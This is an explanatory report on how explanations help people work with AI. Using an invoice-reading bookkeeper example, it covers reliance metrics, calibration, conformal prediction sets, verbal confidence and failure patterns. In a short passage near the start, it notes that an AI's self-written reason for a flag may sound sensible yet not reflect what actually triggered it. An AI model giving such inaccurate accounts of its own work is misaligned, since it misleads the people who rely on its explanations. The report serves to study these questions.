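# Explaining AI capability, intermediate outputs and reasoning to people who work with AI

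## People working with an AI, and four kinds of explanation

In research on people who work with artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is any information about an AI system that helps a person decide what to do with its work. Usually the AI proposes something, and the person responsible for the result accepts the proposal, corrects it or redoes the job by hand. Kashima, Oyama and colleagues (2022) call this AI-advised decision-making in *Trustworthy Human Computation*, with medical diagnosis, recruitment and loan approval as examples. Some AI systems, called agents, carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, and the person working with an agent has to judge when to let it run and when to take over.

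Programs that print explanations go back to the 1970s. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could list the chain of rules behind its advice. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) credits such listings with improving users' trust and insight, but argues that they rested on too narrow an idea of what people want from an explanation. Neural networks are harder to explain because they learn from data and have no such rules to list. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme on this problem. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for that programme, urged experimenters to score the person and the machine as one working unit, rather than either alone. By that standard, an explanation is useful if it leads the person to accept more of the AI's right answers or catch more of its wrong ones.

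### The bookkeeper's four explanations

A bookkeeper uses an AI that reads supplier invoices and proposes the total to pay. Before she opens any invoices, the vendor tells her that the AI gets the total right on 80% of invoices like hers. This figure is a capability assessment, which is information about how well an AI does on a kind of task, independent of any one answer.

Then an invoice comes in, and the AI returns a total of 1,000 euros with a stated confidence of 92%. The total and the confidence together are the algorithmic output, which is what the AI finally returns. In other tasks, the output might be a ranking or a set of options.

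Her screen can also show the three lines that the AI read, which add up to 1,000 euros. The paper invoice has a fourth line, 40 euros for delivery. The list of lines is an intermediate output, something the AI produces while working toward its final output. Here it lets her find an error that she could not have seen from the total alone. An agent's plan and the record of its actions can be used in the same way.

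A reasoning attribution explains what an output is based on. For example, the AI flags another invoice, and the reason shown is that the bank account differs from the one on the supplier's earlier invoices. A separate method can trace this reason, for instance by blanking out the account number and checking whether the flag disappears. The AI can also write the reason itself, but then the reason may sound sensible and still have little to do with what triggered the flag.

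Intermediate outputs and reasoning attributions are easy to confuse because both appear on the screen as "how the AI got there". The invoice lines on the screen are intermediate outputs. They are part of the work, and the bookkeeper can check them against the paper invoice. The reason given for the flag is a reasoning attribution, which is a claim about the work. It can be false even when the flag is correct, and the bookkeeper can't check it from the invoice alone.

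### How the division compares with others

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments in this field and sorts what a system can offer its user into four groups: predictions, information about predictions, information about models and their training data, and other design choices such as workflow and user control. Much of that scheme matches the one in this report. Information about models includes accuracy figures like the bookkeeper's 80%, but also descriptions of how a model weighs its inputs overall. Most reasoning attributions fall under information about predictions, as do confidence scores, which this report groups with the outputs they qualify.

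The main difference is that the survey has no separate heading for intermediate outputs. Lai and colleagues classify multi-step systems under predictions. One of their examples is a program for cutting calories from a recipe, which first picks the ingredient with the most calories and then proposes substitutes. This classification does little harm for a two-step program, but intermediate outputs need their own heading when an agent takes two hundred steps before it returns anything, because most of what its user could check is in those steps.

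The National Academies committee defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system" and splits it by time into display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, and explainability, which looks back at the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. A list of lines that fills up as the AI reads would count as display transparency, and the reason for a flag as explainability. The committee also wants users to know a system's capabilities, limits and confidence. It separates the two kinds of transparency because, in fast-moving military operations, it expects people to decide from the live display and have no attention to spare for explanations. Explanations would then help mainly later, by improving people's understanding of the system. Invoices are less urgent, so the bookkeeper can use both. Someone supervising several agents at once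 is probably closer to the military case.

### Reliance and mental models

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as the behaviour of adhering to or overriding an AI's recommendations. For the bookkeeper, this means accepting or overriding a proposed total. The same person can show both over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones.

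Two rates describe her behaviour more exactly. The agreement rate is the share of the AI's correct answers that she accepts. The recovery rate is the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with the right one. Rejecting a wrong total is not enough for a recovery, since she may add up the lines incorrectly and enter a different wrong total. In the yes-or-no decisions that Schoeffer and colleagues analyse, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one.

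The bookkeeper's choices depend on her mental model of the AI, which is her beliefs about what it does well, what it does badly and what it will do next. Kashima and colleagues, drawing on work by Gagan Bansal and others, stress one part of this model, the "error boundary" that separates the cases where the AI tends to fail from the rest. If the bookkeeper has noticed that the AI makes mistakes on handwritten invoices, she knows to check those more carefully. The National Academies committee warns that such knowledge becomes outdated when a system keeps learning and its capabilities change.

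The hoped-for result is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair do better than the AI. The difference matters if the bookkeeper is more accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI gets 80% of totals right, she gets 90% right unaided, and together they get 82% right. They have done better than the AI, but the firm has lost accuracy by buying the software, though it may have saved time. In experiments, pairs often do worse than their better member would alone.

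### The arithmetic of a pair

Schoeffer and colleagues start from a simple identity. A final decision is correct if the person accepted a right recommendation or correctly overrode a wrong one, so the pair's accuracy is the sum of those two shares. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *g* for the agreement rate and *r* for the recovery rate. The AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person keeps a fraction *g* of them. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the person repairs a fraction *r* of those. Hence:

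joint accuracy = *a*·*g* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

Suppose the bookkeeper checks the AI's totals for 1,000 invoices. If *a* = 0.8, the AI gets 800 totals right. If *g* = 0.9, she accepts 720 of those and wrongly changes the other 80. If *r* = 0.3, she corrects 60 of the 200 wrong totals, so the pair gets 780 right, or 78%. That is worse than the 80% the firm would have got right by paying whatever the AI proposed. If *r* = 0.5, she corrects 100, and the pair gets 82% right.

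The pair beats the AI when her repairs outnumber the right answers she spoils:

(1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·(1 − *g*)

In the example, she must correct 80 of the AI's 200 wrong totals to offset the 80 right ones she spoils, so she breaks even at *r* = 0.4. To improve on the AI alone, her recovery rate must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which she rejects right answers. That factor is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. With the better AI and the same *g* of 0.9, she would spoil 95 right totals in a thousand and have only 50 wrong ones to correct, so the pair would be less accurate than the AI alone even if she corrected all 50. As an AI improves, a human check that used to help can therefore start to reduce accuracy, even if the person checks just as well as before.

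A recovery rate of 0.4 is also about what people achieved in at least one experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice that combined several types of data. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Rates will vary with the task, but this result doesn't suggest that the break-even point is easy to reach.

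How often a person follows an AI's advice is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions will be together. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. The pair scores 100% if the person follows the seven correct recommendations, but 40% if all three overrides fall on correct ones. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad and overrides at random can expect 58%. They also prove that, in general, the pair's expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's unless the person has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

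Reporting only final accuracy hides just as much. In another of their examples, two hypothetical explanations each raise a human-AI pair's accuracy from 50% to 60%, using the same AI, which is right 70% of the time. With the first explanation, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, and override every error. With the second, they follow 90% and catch no errors. The formula's recovery rate is therefore 100% in the first case and zero in the second, but the two explanations would look equally good in an experiment that reported only accuracy.

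Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these failings by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. They first compute the best score attainable in the experiment. Then they compute the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but in the most promising cases. The difference between those two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from picking the wrong cases. A bookkeeper with the first problem needs to change how often she follows the AI, whereas one with the second needs help judging which invoices to follow it on, and an overall accuracy figure is no help with that.

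### Why a trust rating is not a score

Many experiments also ask people how far they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, insist on distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while reliance is behaviour that can be observed case by case. A user may rate a system highly mainly because it agrees with her, even when she is wrong, and another may have to rely on a system she distrusts. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were in the second position, including one who thought AI was terrible at maths but used it at two in the morning because nobody else was available.

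Ratings are useful for finding out what people believe, but they are a poor substitute for counting people's errors. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, yet their ratings of the two still differed somewhat. They had apparently noticed something that they did not act on.

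*Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people check factual claims with an AI's help and reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the system and following its advice. It also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups. These figures are hard to reconcile because neither trust nor reliance differed noticeably between groups, and one of the signs may be a misprint. The behavioural data are clearer, with participants using the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Their alternative was to "do more research", so the experiment shows how often they declined to accept a wrong verdict, but not how often they would have found the right one.

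Behavioural measures have traps of their own. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 report final accuracy, 8 the fraction of cases in which people agreed with the AI, and 8 the fraction in which they switched after seeing its advice. Agreement counts shared mistakes as readily as shared successes, and a switch may go from right to wrong. The reviewers therefore lay out every combination of first decision, advice and final decision, and compare how two common schemes label them. Adapted to the bookkeeper, with "no verdict" where a scheme draws no conclusion, the combinations look like this:

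| Her first total | AI's total | Final total | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | no verdict |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | no verdict |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
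| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | no verdict |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | no verdict |

The agreement and recovery rates belong to the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. The last row shows the weakness of this view. If the bookkeeper had already reached the right total, we can't tell from her agreement with the AI whether she can recognise good advice. Suppose the AI gives 100 correct totals. Her own first total matches 85 of them, and she finally accepts 90. Her 90% agreement rate looks excellent, but she switched to the AI's total in only 5 of the 15 cases where she had started out wrong. The appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and others proposed in 2023, measures this share (here a third) as "relative AI reliance". It also measures "relative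 self-reliance", the share of cases in which she keeps her total when she started out right and the AI was wrong.

These finer measures require the experimenter to know what the person thought before seeing the advice, so 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to decide once before seeing it and again afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues object that much real work involves no independent first decision, and that people who have committed to an answer tend to stay near it. A bookkeeper who had to total every invoice before looking at the screen would have little need for the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments, most participants were lay people, and seven experiments simulated the AI, so the reported rates may not apply to someone who reads invoices for a living.

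All of these measures require knowing which answer was right, which is easy for an invoice total. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed the measures mostly for such cases, where there is a fixed correct answer and a person either accepts or rejects the AI's output. Text or code from generative AI often meets neither condition. If the bookkeeper's AI drafts a letter disputing a charge, she may keep half and rewrite the rest, so neither *g* nor *r* has an obvious value.

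## Answers, alternatives and stated confidence

Besides adding up invoices, the bookkeeper's AI assigns each one to an expense account. For an invoice from a hardware shop, it might return only "repairs". She can accept or replace that answer, but she can't tell from it whether it needs checking. A ranked list with repairs first and office supplies second gives her an alternative to consider if the top answer looks wrong, but it doesn't show how close the two were. Probabilities show this. If the AI gives 45% to repairs, 35% to office supplies, 15% to travel and 5% to training, the top two are close, whereas 96% for repairs leaves only 4% for all the other accounts.

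Probabilities also let people consider how bad a mistake would be. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may well move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain even though it probably won't rain.

A set of possible answers, such as "repairs or office supplies", narrows the choice without ranking the remaining options, and a longer set signals more doubt. Confidence stated in words, such as "I am fairly sure this is repairs", is easy to read but vague.

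An AI can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and found that withholding bad predictions reduced the harm from following the AI too readily, but increased false negatives. The experimenters used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, but a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

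### Calibration

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. If the AI states 90% confidence on each of 100 invoices and about 90 of the answers are right, it is calibrated at that level, and if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between stated confidence and the percentage right, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the AI gets 70 of those 100 invoices right, and also states 60% on 300 others and gets 180 right, the gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is (100 × 20 + 300 × 0) / 400, or 5 percentage points.

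An AI's stated confidence can be calibrated without being useful. An AI that is right on 80% of invoices and states 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which invoices to check. To help with that choice, confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin flip would.

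A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence is poorly calibrated. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 placed puzzle pieces with a mean rescaled confidence of 53.1% and an accuracy of 53.4%. These averages matched closely because overconfidence on some placements cancelled out underconfidence on others. The calibration error was still almost 16 points, and the AUC was only 0.62.

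Neural networks tend to be overconfident, but developers can often correct this by fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to accuracy on past cases. Nizri and colleagues did this for a rain forecasting model and reduced its calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, with almost no change in accuracy.

### From probabilities to a set of options

Split conformal prediction turns an AI's probabilities into a set that contains the right option at a rate chosen in advance. It needs past cases with known answers that played no part in training the AI. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

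1. Score each past case as 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the right answer. The score is high when the AI thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, take as the threshold the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, include every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

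Suppose the bookkeeper has nine past invoices and wants 80% coverage. Their scores are 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.92. The rank is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and an account is included in the set if its probability is at least 30%. For the hardware shop's invoice, the set is repairs (45%) and office supplies (35%). An invoice with 96% on repairs gets a set containing only repairs. If no account reaches 30%, the set is empty and she gets no suggestion.

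The eighth score is used because of how the new invoice's score for its right account ranks alongside the nine old scores. If the new invoice is the same sort of case as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The right account is in the set whenever that rank is eight or lower, which happens 8 times in 10. This argument does not require calibrated probabilities, although poor ones produce long sets. It does require the ten cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the firm starts buying from a different kind of supplier, the guarantee no longer holds.

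Nine cases can't support much more than this. At 95% coverage, the rule requires the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every account. Too few cases also limit what can be certified about rare, serious errors in medicine. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could certify a 5% limit on severe errors for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images, but no 1% limit in any of its three imaging settings. Even with no errors, certifying a 1% limit would have required more severe cases than the data contained.

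The 80% is also an average over cases. If four invoices in five are typed, sets that cover 95% of typed invoices and only 20% of handwritten ones still reach 80% overall. Hullman and colleagues criticize some applied papers for calling the sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise.

It is harder to define what counts as containing the right answer when the output is free text. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) covers sets of whole written reports, and the guarantee is that at least one report in the set is admissible. An automatic check against a reference report can mark down a correct finding that the reference omitted, so the method relies on radiologists to judge the reports against the image.

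The benefit of a set is clearest when the top answer is wrong. In the cancer classification tasks of *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases that the model misclassified. One patient's set held three labels that differed on a tumour marker called HER2, which showed the doctor what to test next.

### What people do with a set

A person given a set of possible answers still has to choose one. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can do this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers in no particular order, and 50 saw a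 conformal set. The lists and the sets contained the right answer about equally often.

People did better with sets than with top-three lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. The sets were shorter than the lists, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, and helped most when they held a single label. When the experimenters lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

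The result is less impressive when judged as complementary performance. The model's top answer was right on 67.2% of the emotions, eight percentage points better than people with sets, and the model alone was also more accurate on names. On the photographs, people beat the model even without help. For objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

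None of these participants saw the model's single best answer marked as such. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with that display. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images with no help, the top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Sets did no better than the other displays on ordinary images, and sometimes did worse, but they did better on images that the experimenters had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost.

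Calibration probably explains much of the difference. The model's probabilities were reliable on ordinary images, so a set left out useful information, but they were unreliable on distorted images. The length of the set also matters. With 1,000 possible labels, 56% of the ordinary images had a set of at most one label, but about 5% had a set of more than 60.

A set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so people have to decide for themselves how to use it. Some participants in that experiment chose a label first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others considered only the labels in the set. Hullman and colleagues point out that this makes the value of a set hard to predict, whereas a rational person with no other information can use a calibrated probability to determine exactly what to do.

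### What people do with a confidence score

People notice an AI's confidence score, but it often affects their own confidence and decisions less than one might expect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

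Better calibration may not change much either. Nizri and colleagues showed people a model's probability and asked 150 of them to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity and 175 to decide whether to approve a loan. People's decisions tracked calibrated probabilities about as closely as uncalibrated ones, and their trust ratings didn't differ. Correcting the displayed probabilities for how people perceive them did bring decisions closer to the model. According to prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the weighting curve in this experiment, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the corrected display shows roughly 90% when the true chance is 80%.

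I would not conclude from this that calibration is unimportant.

The uncalibrated models were off by only about 9 and 6 points, which left little to correct, and people can follow a model more closely without making better decisions. In contrast, *Believing without Seeing* (2025) found that when people saw scores for how accurate an AI's explanation was, the scores' calibration error accounted for about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy and over-reliance. However, the comparison covered only a handful of score types.

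People can also learn to correct for an AI's poor calibration if they find out each time whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from the stated confidence alone whether an AI's answer was correct, over 50 trials with immediate feedback. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten with a standard AI, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. With a fourth AI, which was more often right when its confidence was low, accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned this pattern.

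The experimenters describe the learning with a short formula, in which *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the stated number. Both shift after each trial in proportion to the person's error. People started with *b* at about 0.6, so they took a stated 50% for about 65%. With an overconfident AI they only had to lower *b*, but with the reversed one they had to make *w* negative. The task was easy to learn, since right and wrong answers had such different confidence levels that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. People have far less to learn from when feedback is delayed, as when a bookkeeper hears about a mistake from an auditor months later.

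### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually don't show a confidence number, so readers judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 participants could do this. GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic fields, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The experimenters had also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants.

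People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong that the explanations did not convey.

Another 179 of the participants saw rewritten explanations, which opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and came in three lengths: long, short, or just the answer with its expression of certainty. As expected, more certain wording strongly raised people's confidence. Longer explanations also raised it, but people were no better at spotting wrong answers with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57).

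Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, to simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most had no specialist knowledge to help them replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

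### Confident errors

Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some errors with high confidence. Suppose the AI gets 800 of 1,000 invoice totals right, as before, and is calibrated, stating 95% confidence for half of them and 65% for the other half. Then 25 of the confident totals and 175 of the doubtful ones are wrong. A bookkeeper who checks only the doubtful half and corrects every error there raises accuracy from 80% to 97.5%. The remaining 25 errors are in totals she didn't check because the stated confidence was high. Short conformal sets have the same weakness. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, sets of at most one label missed the right label for about 4% of ordinary images.

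Her own doubts might still catch some of these errors, but a confident AI can weaken those doubts. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied this effect. According to Koch's summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

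### When the person knows something the AI does not

Suppose the AI states 70% confidence in each of 100 invoice totals, and 70 of them are right. Twenty of the invoices come from suppliers who list delivery charges on a separate sheet, which the bookkeeper has but the AI has never seen. Only 4 of those 20 totals (20%) are right, compared with 66 of the other 80 (82.5%). The 70% is calibrated across all 100 totals, but it is far too high for the first group and too low for the second.

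She can try to adjust the number herself, but she would need to know what the AI has already taken into account. If the AI has learned that these suppliers' totals are often wrong, lowering the 70% for that reason counts the same fact twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this problem with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the experimenters controlled which cards the players saw. In one group, when the share of red cards in the pile was higher than the AI's probability, players tended to see black cards, so their own evidence was misleading. When a player's first guess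 was not the best one, players in this group ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the other groups.

The pair call the missing property alignment. It means that when the AI and the person are both more confident in an outcome, that outcome should be at least as likely as when both are less confident. Recalibrating the AI separately for different levels of the player's confidence improved alignment, but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. In follow-up work, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also makes it faster to learn the best way to use the AI's confidence.

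The general argument is in Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They define calibration relative to a grouping Φ of the cases. A predictor *f* is calibrated for Φ if the probability it gives to an answer *y* in case *x* equals the average rate of that answer in the group to which *x* belongs:

*f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) = P(*y* | Φ(*x*))

A calibrated predictor gives the overall rate for every case if all cases form one group, and the true probability of each case if every distinguishable case is its own group. The AI and the bookkeeper can each be calibrated for a different grouping, and hers may depend on a sheet of paper that the AI has never seen.

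A firm might therefore let software combine her verdict with the AI's probability. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even the best such rule is not calibrated for the person's grouping, because she gives it only her verdict. She may reject one total because the delivery sheet contradicts it and another on a hunch. If the AI's probability is the same for both, the rule has to treat them alike. The combination can still do better than either alone, because her verdict adds information the AI lacks.

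Alternatively, software can assign each invoice to her or to the AI. This minimises errors only if the software can identify the invoices on which she is more accurate than the AI, which it can't do when the difference depends on information only she has. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, while she is right 95% of the time with suppliers she knows and 55% with the rest. If the suppliers she knows make up half the invoices but the software can't identify them, it has only her average of 75% to use and assigns her every invoice. Assigning her only the suppliers she knows, and the rest to the AI, would raise accuracy to 82.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore favour combining over delegating where people have a lot of information that the AI lacks.

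## Telling people where the AI succeeds and fails

Before the bookkeeper starts using the AI, a capability assessment can show her which kinds of invoices it reads badly. If nobody tells her, she has to work this out from the answers she happens to have seen, and experiments suggest that people do this poorly.

### What people infer from a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They use the term "human generalization function" for how a person who has seen an AI answer one question changes their mind about whether it will get another one right. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from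 79 tasks ranging from school subjects and law to reasoning puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their first estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict which pairs would change someone's mind after training on the examples, with an AUC of 0.81. By its estimates, people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). Difficulty seems to matter too. When a model fails an easy question, people lower their estimates for hard ones, but passing an easy question raises their estimates little. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) also found in laboratory experiments that people judged an AI by what humans find easy or hard.

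What is hard for an AI can be quite different from what is hard for people, so judging it as we would sensibly judge a colleague can mislead us. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of football players swapping positions and then got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the next question right.

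A stronger model can therefore do worse on the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if a user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three subjects, it gets a third of the work wrong. The user trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes.

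To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. Let *y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will be right. The score for one answer, before rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, is:

*y*·*b* + α·(1 − *y*)·(1 − *b*)

The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. Each value corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379.

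The reversal is small, and no one in the study handed work to a model. The beliefs in the final comparison were BERT's estimates of what people would think, and all eight models are long out of date. The study gives good reason to think that user expectations can cancel out some of a model's advantage, but it is weak evidence about how often they do.

Experience with an AI may not be enough to correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Participants also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

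### Accuracy by kind of case

The vendor's figure of 80% is an average over different kinds of invoice. Suppose 75% of the bookkeeper's invoices are typed, and the AI gets 92% of their totals right. The other 25% are handwritten, and it gets only 44% of those right. Overall accuracy is still 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 44% = 80%.

With the two separate figures, she can divide the work. If she reads only the handwritten totals herself and gets 70% of them right, joint accuracy is 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 70% = 86.5%. She reads a quarter of the invoices and never has to decide whether a particular answer from the AI looks trustworthy. The gain depends on her own skill, because if she got only 44% of handwritten totals right, taking them over would not improve accuracy.

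It can also help to know which kind of mistake an AI tends to make. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to judge from video clips whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or stalled. The three simulated AIs in the study were equally accurate overall but differed in how often they missed stalls and raised false alarms. Volunteers improved with an AI that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms, because they were better at recognising flowing vessels and could reject the false alarms fairly easily. Advice sometimes helped and sometimes hurt volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI.

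### Which failures are worth teaching

A failure pattern is a description of a kind of case that an AI often gets wrong, such as "handwritten invoices". Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group / its right answers in the group

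For 1,000 of the bookkeeper's invoices, the figures are:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 110 | 140 | 70% | 1.27 |
| Typed | 690 | 60 | 30% | 0.09 |
| All invoices | 800 | 200 | 100% | 0.25 |

"Handwritten invoices" is a good pattern by both measures. It accounts for most of the errors, and within the group the AI is wrong more often than right. The last row shows why coverage isn't enough. A warning about "invoices" would cover every error, but it would be useless to someone who handles only invoices.

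Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means one wrong answer in three, but say the right threshold depends on the stakes. In medical diagnosis, one wrong answer in four might already deserve a warning.

They then looked for such groups in existing test results. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled by skill, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. A user of GPT-4o would have less to remember, but the lesson would not cover almost nine-tenths of the model's errors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and different labels might reveal groups that these ones miss. But if the errors of newer models are even more scattered, teaching failure patterns will become less useful.

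Neither measure accounts for how well the person would do in the AI's place. A pattern with high coverage and a high error ratio is of little use to a bookkeeper who can't read the handwriting either.

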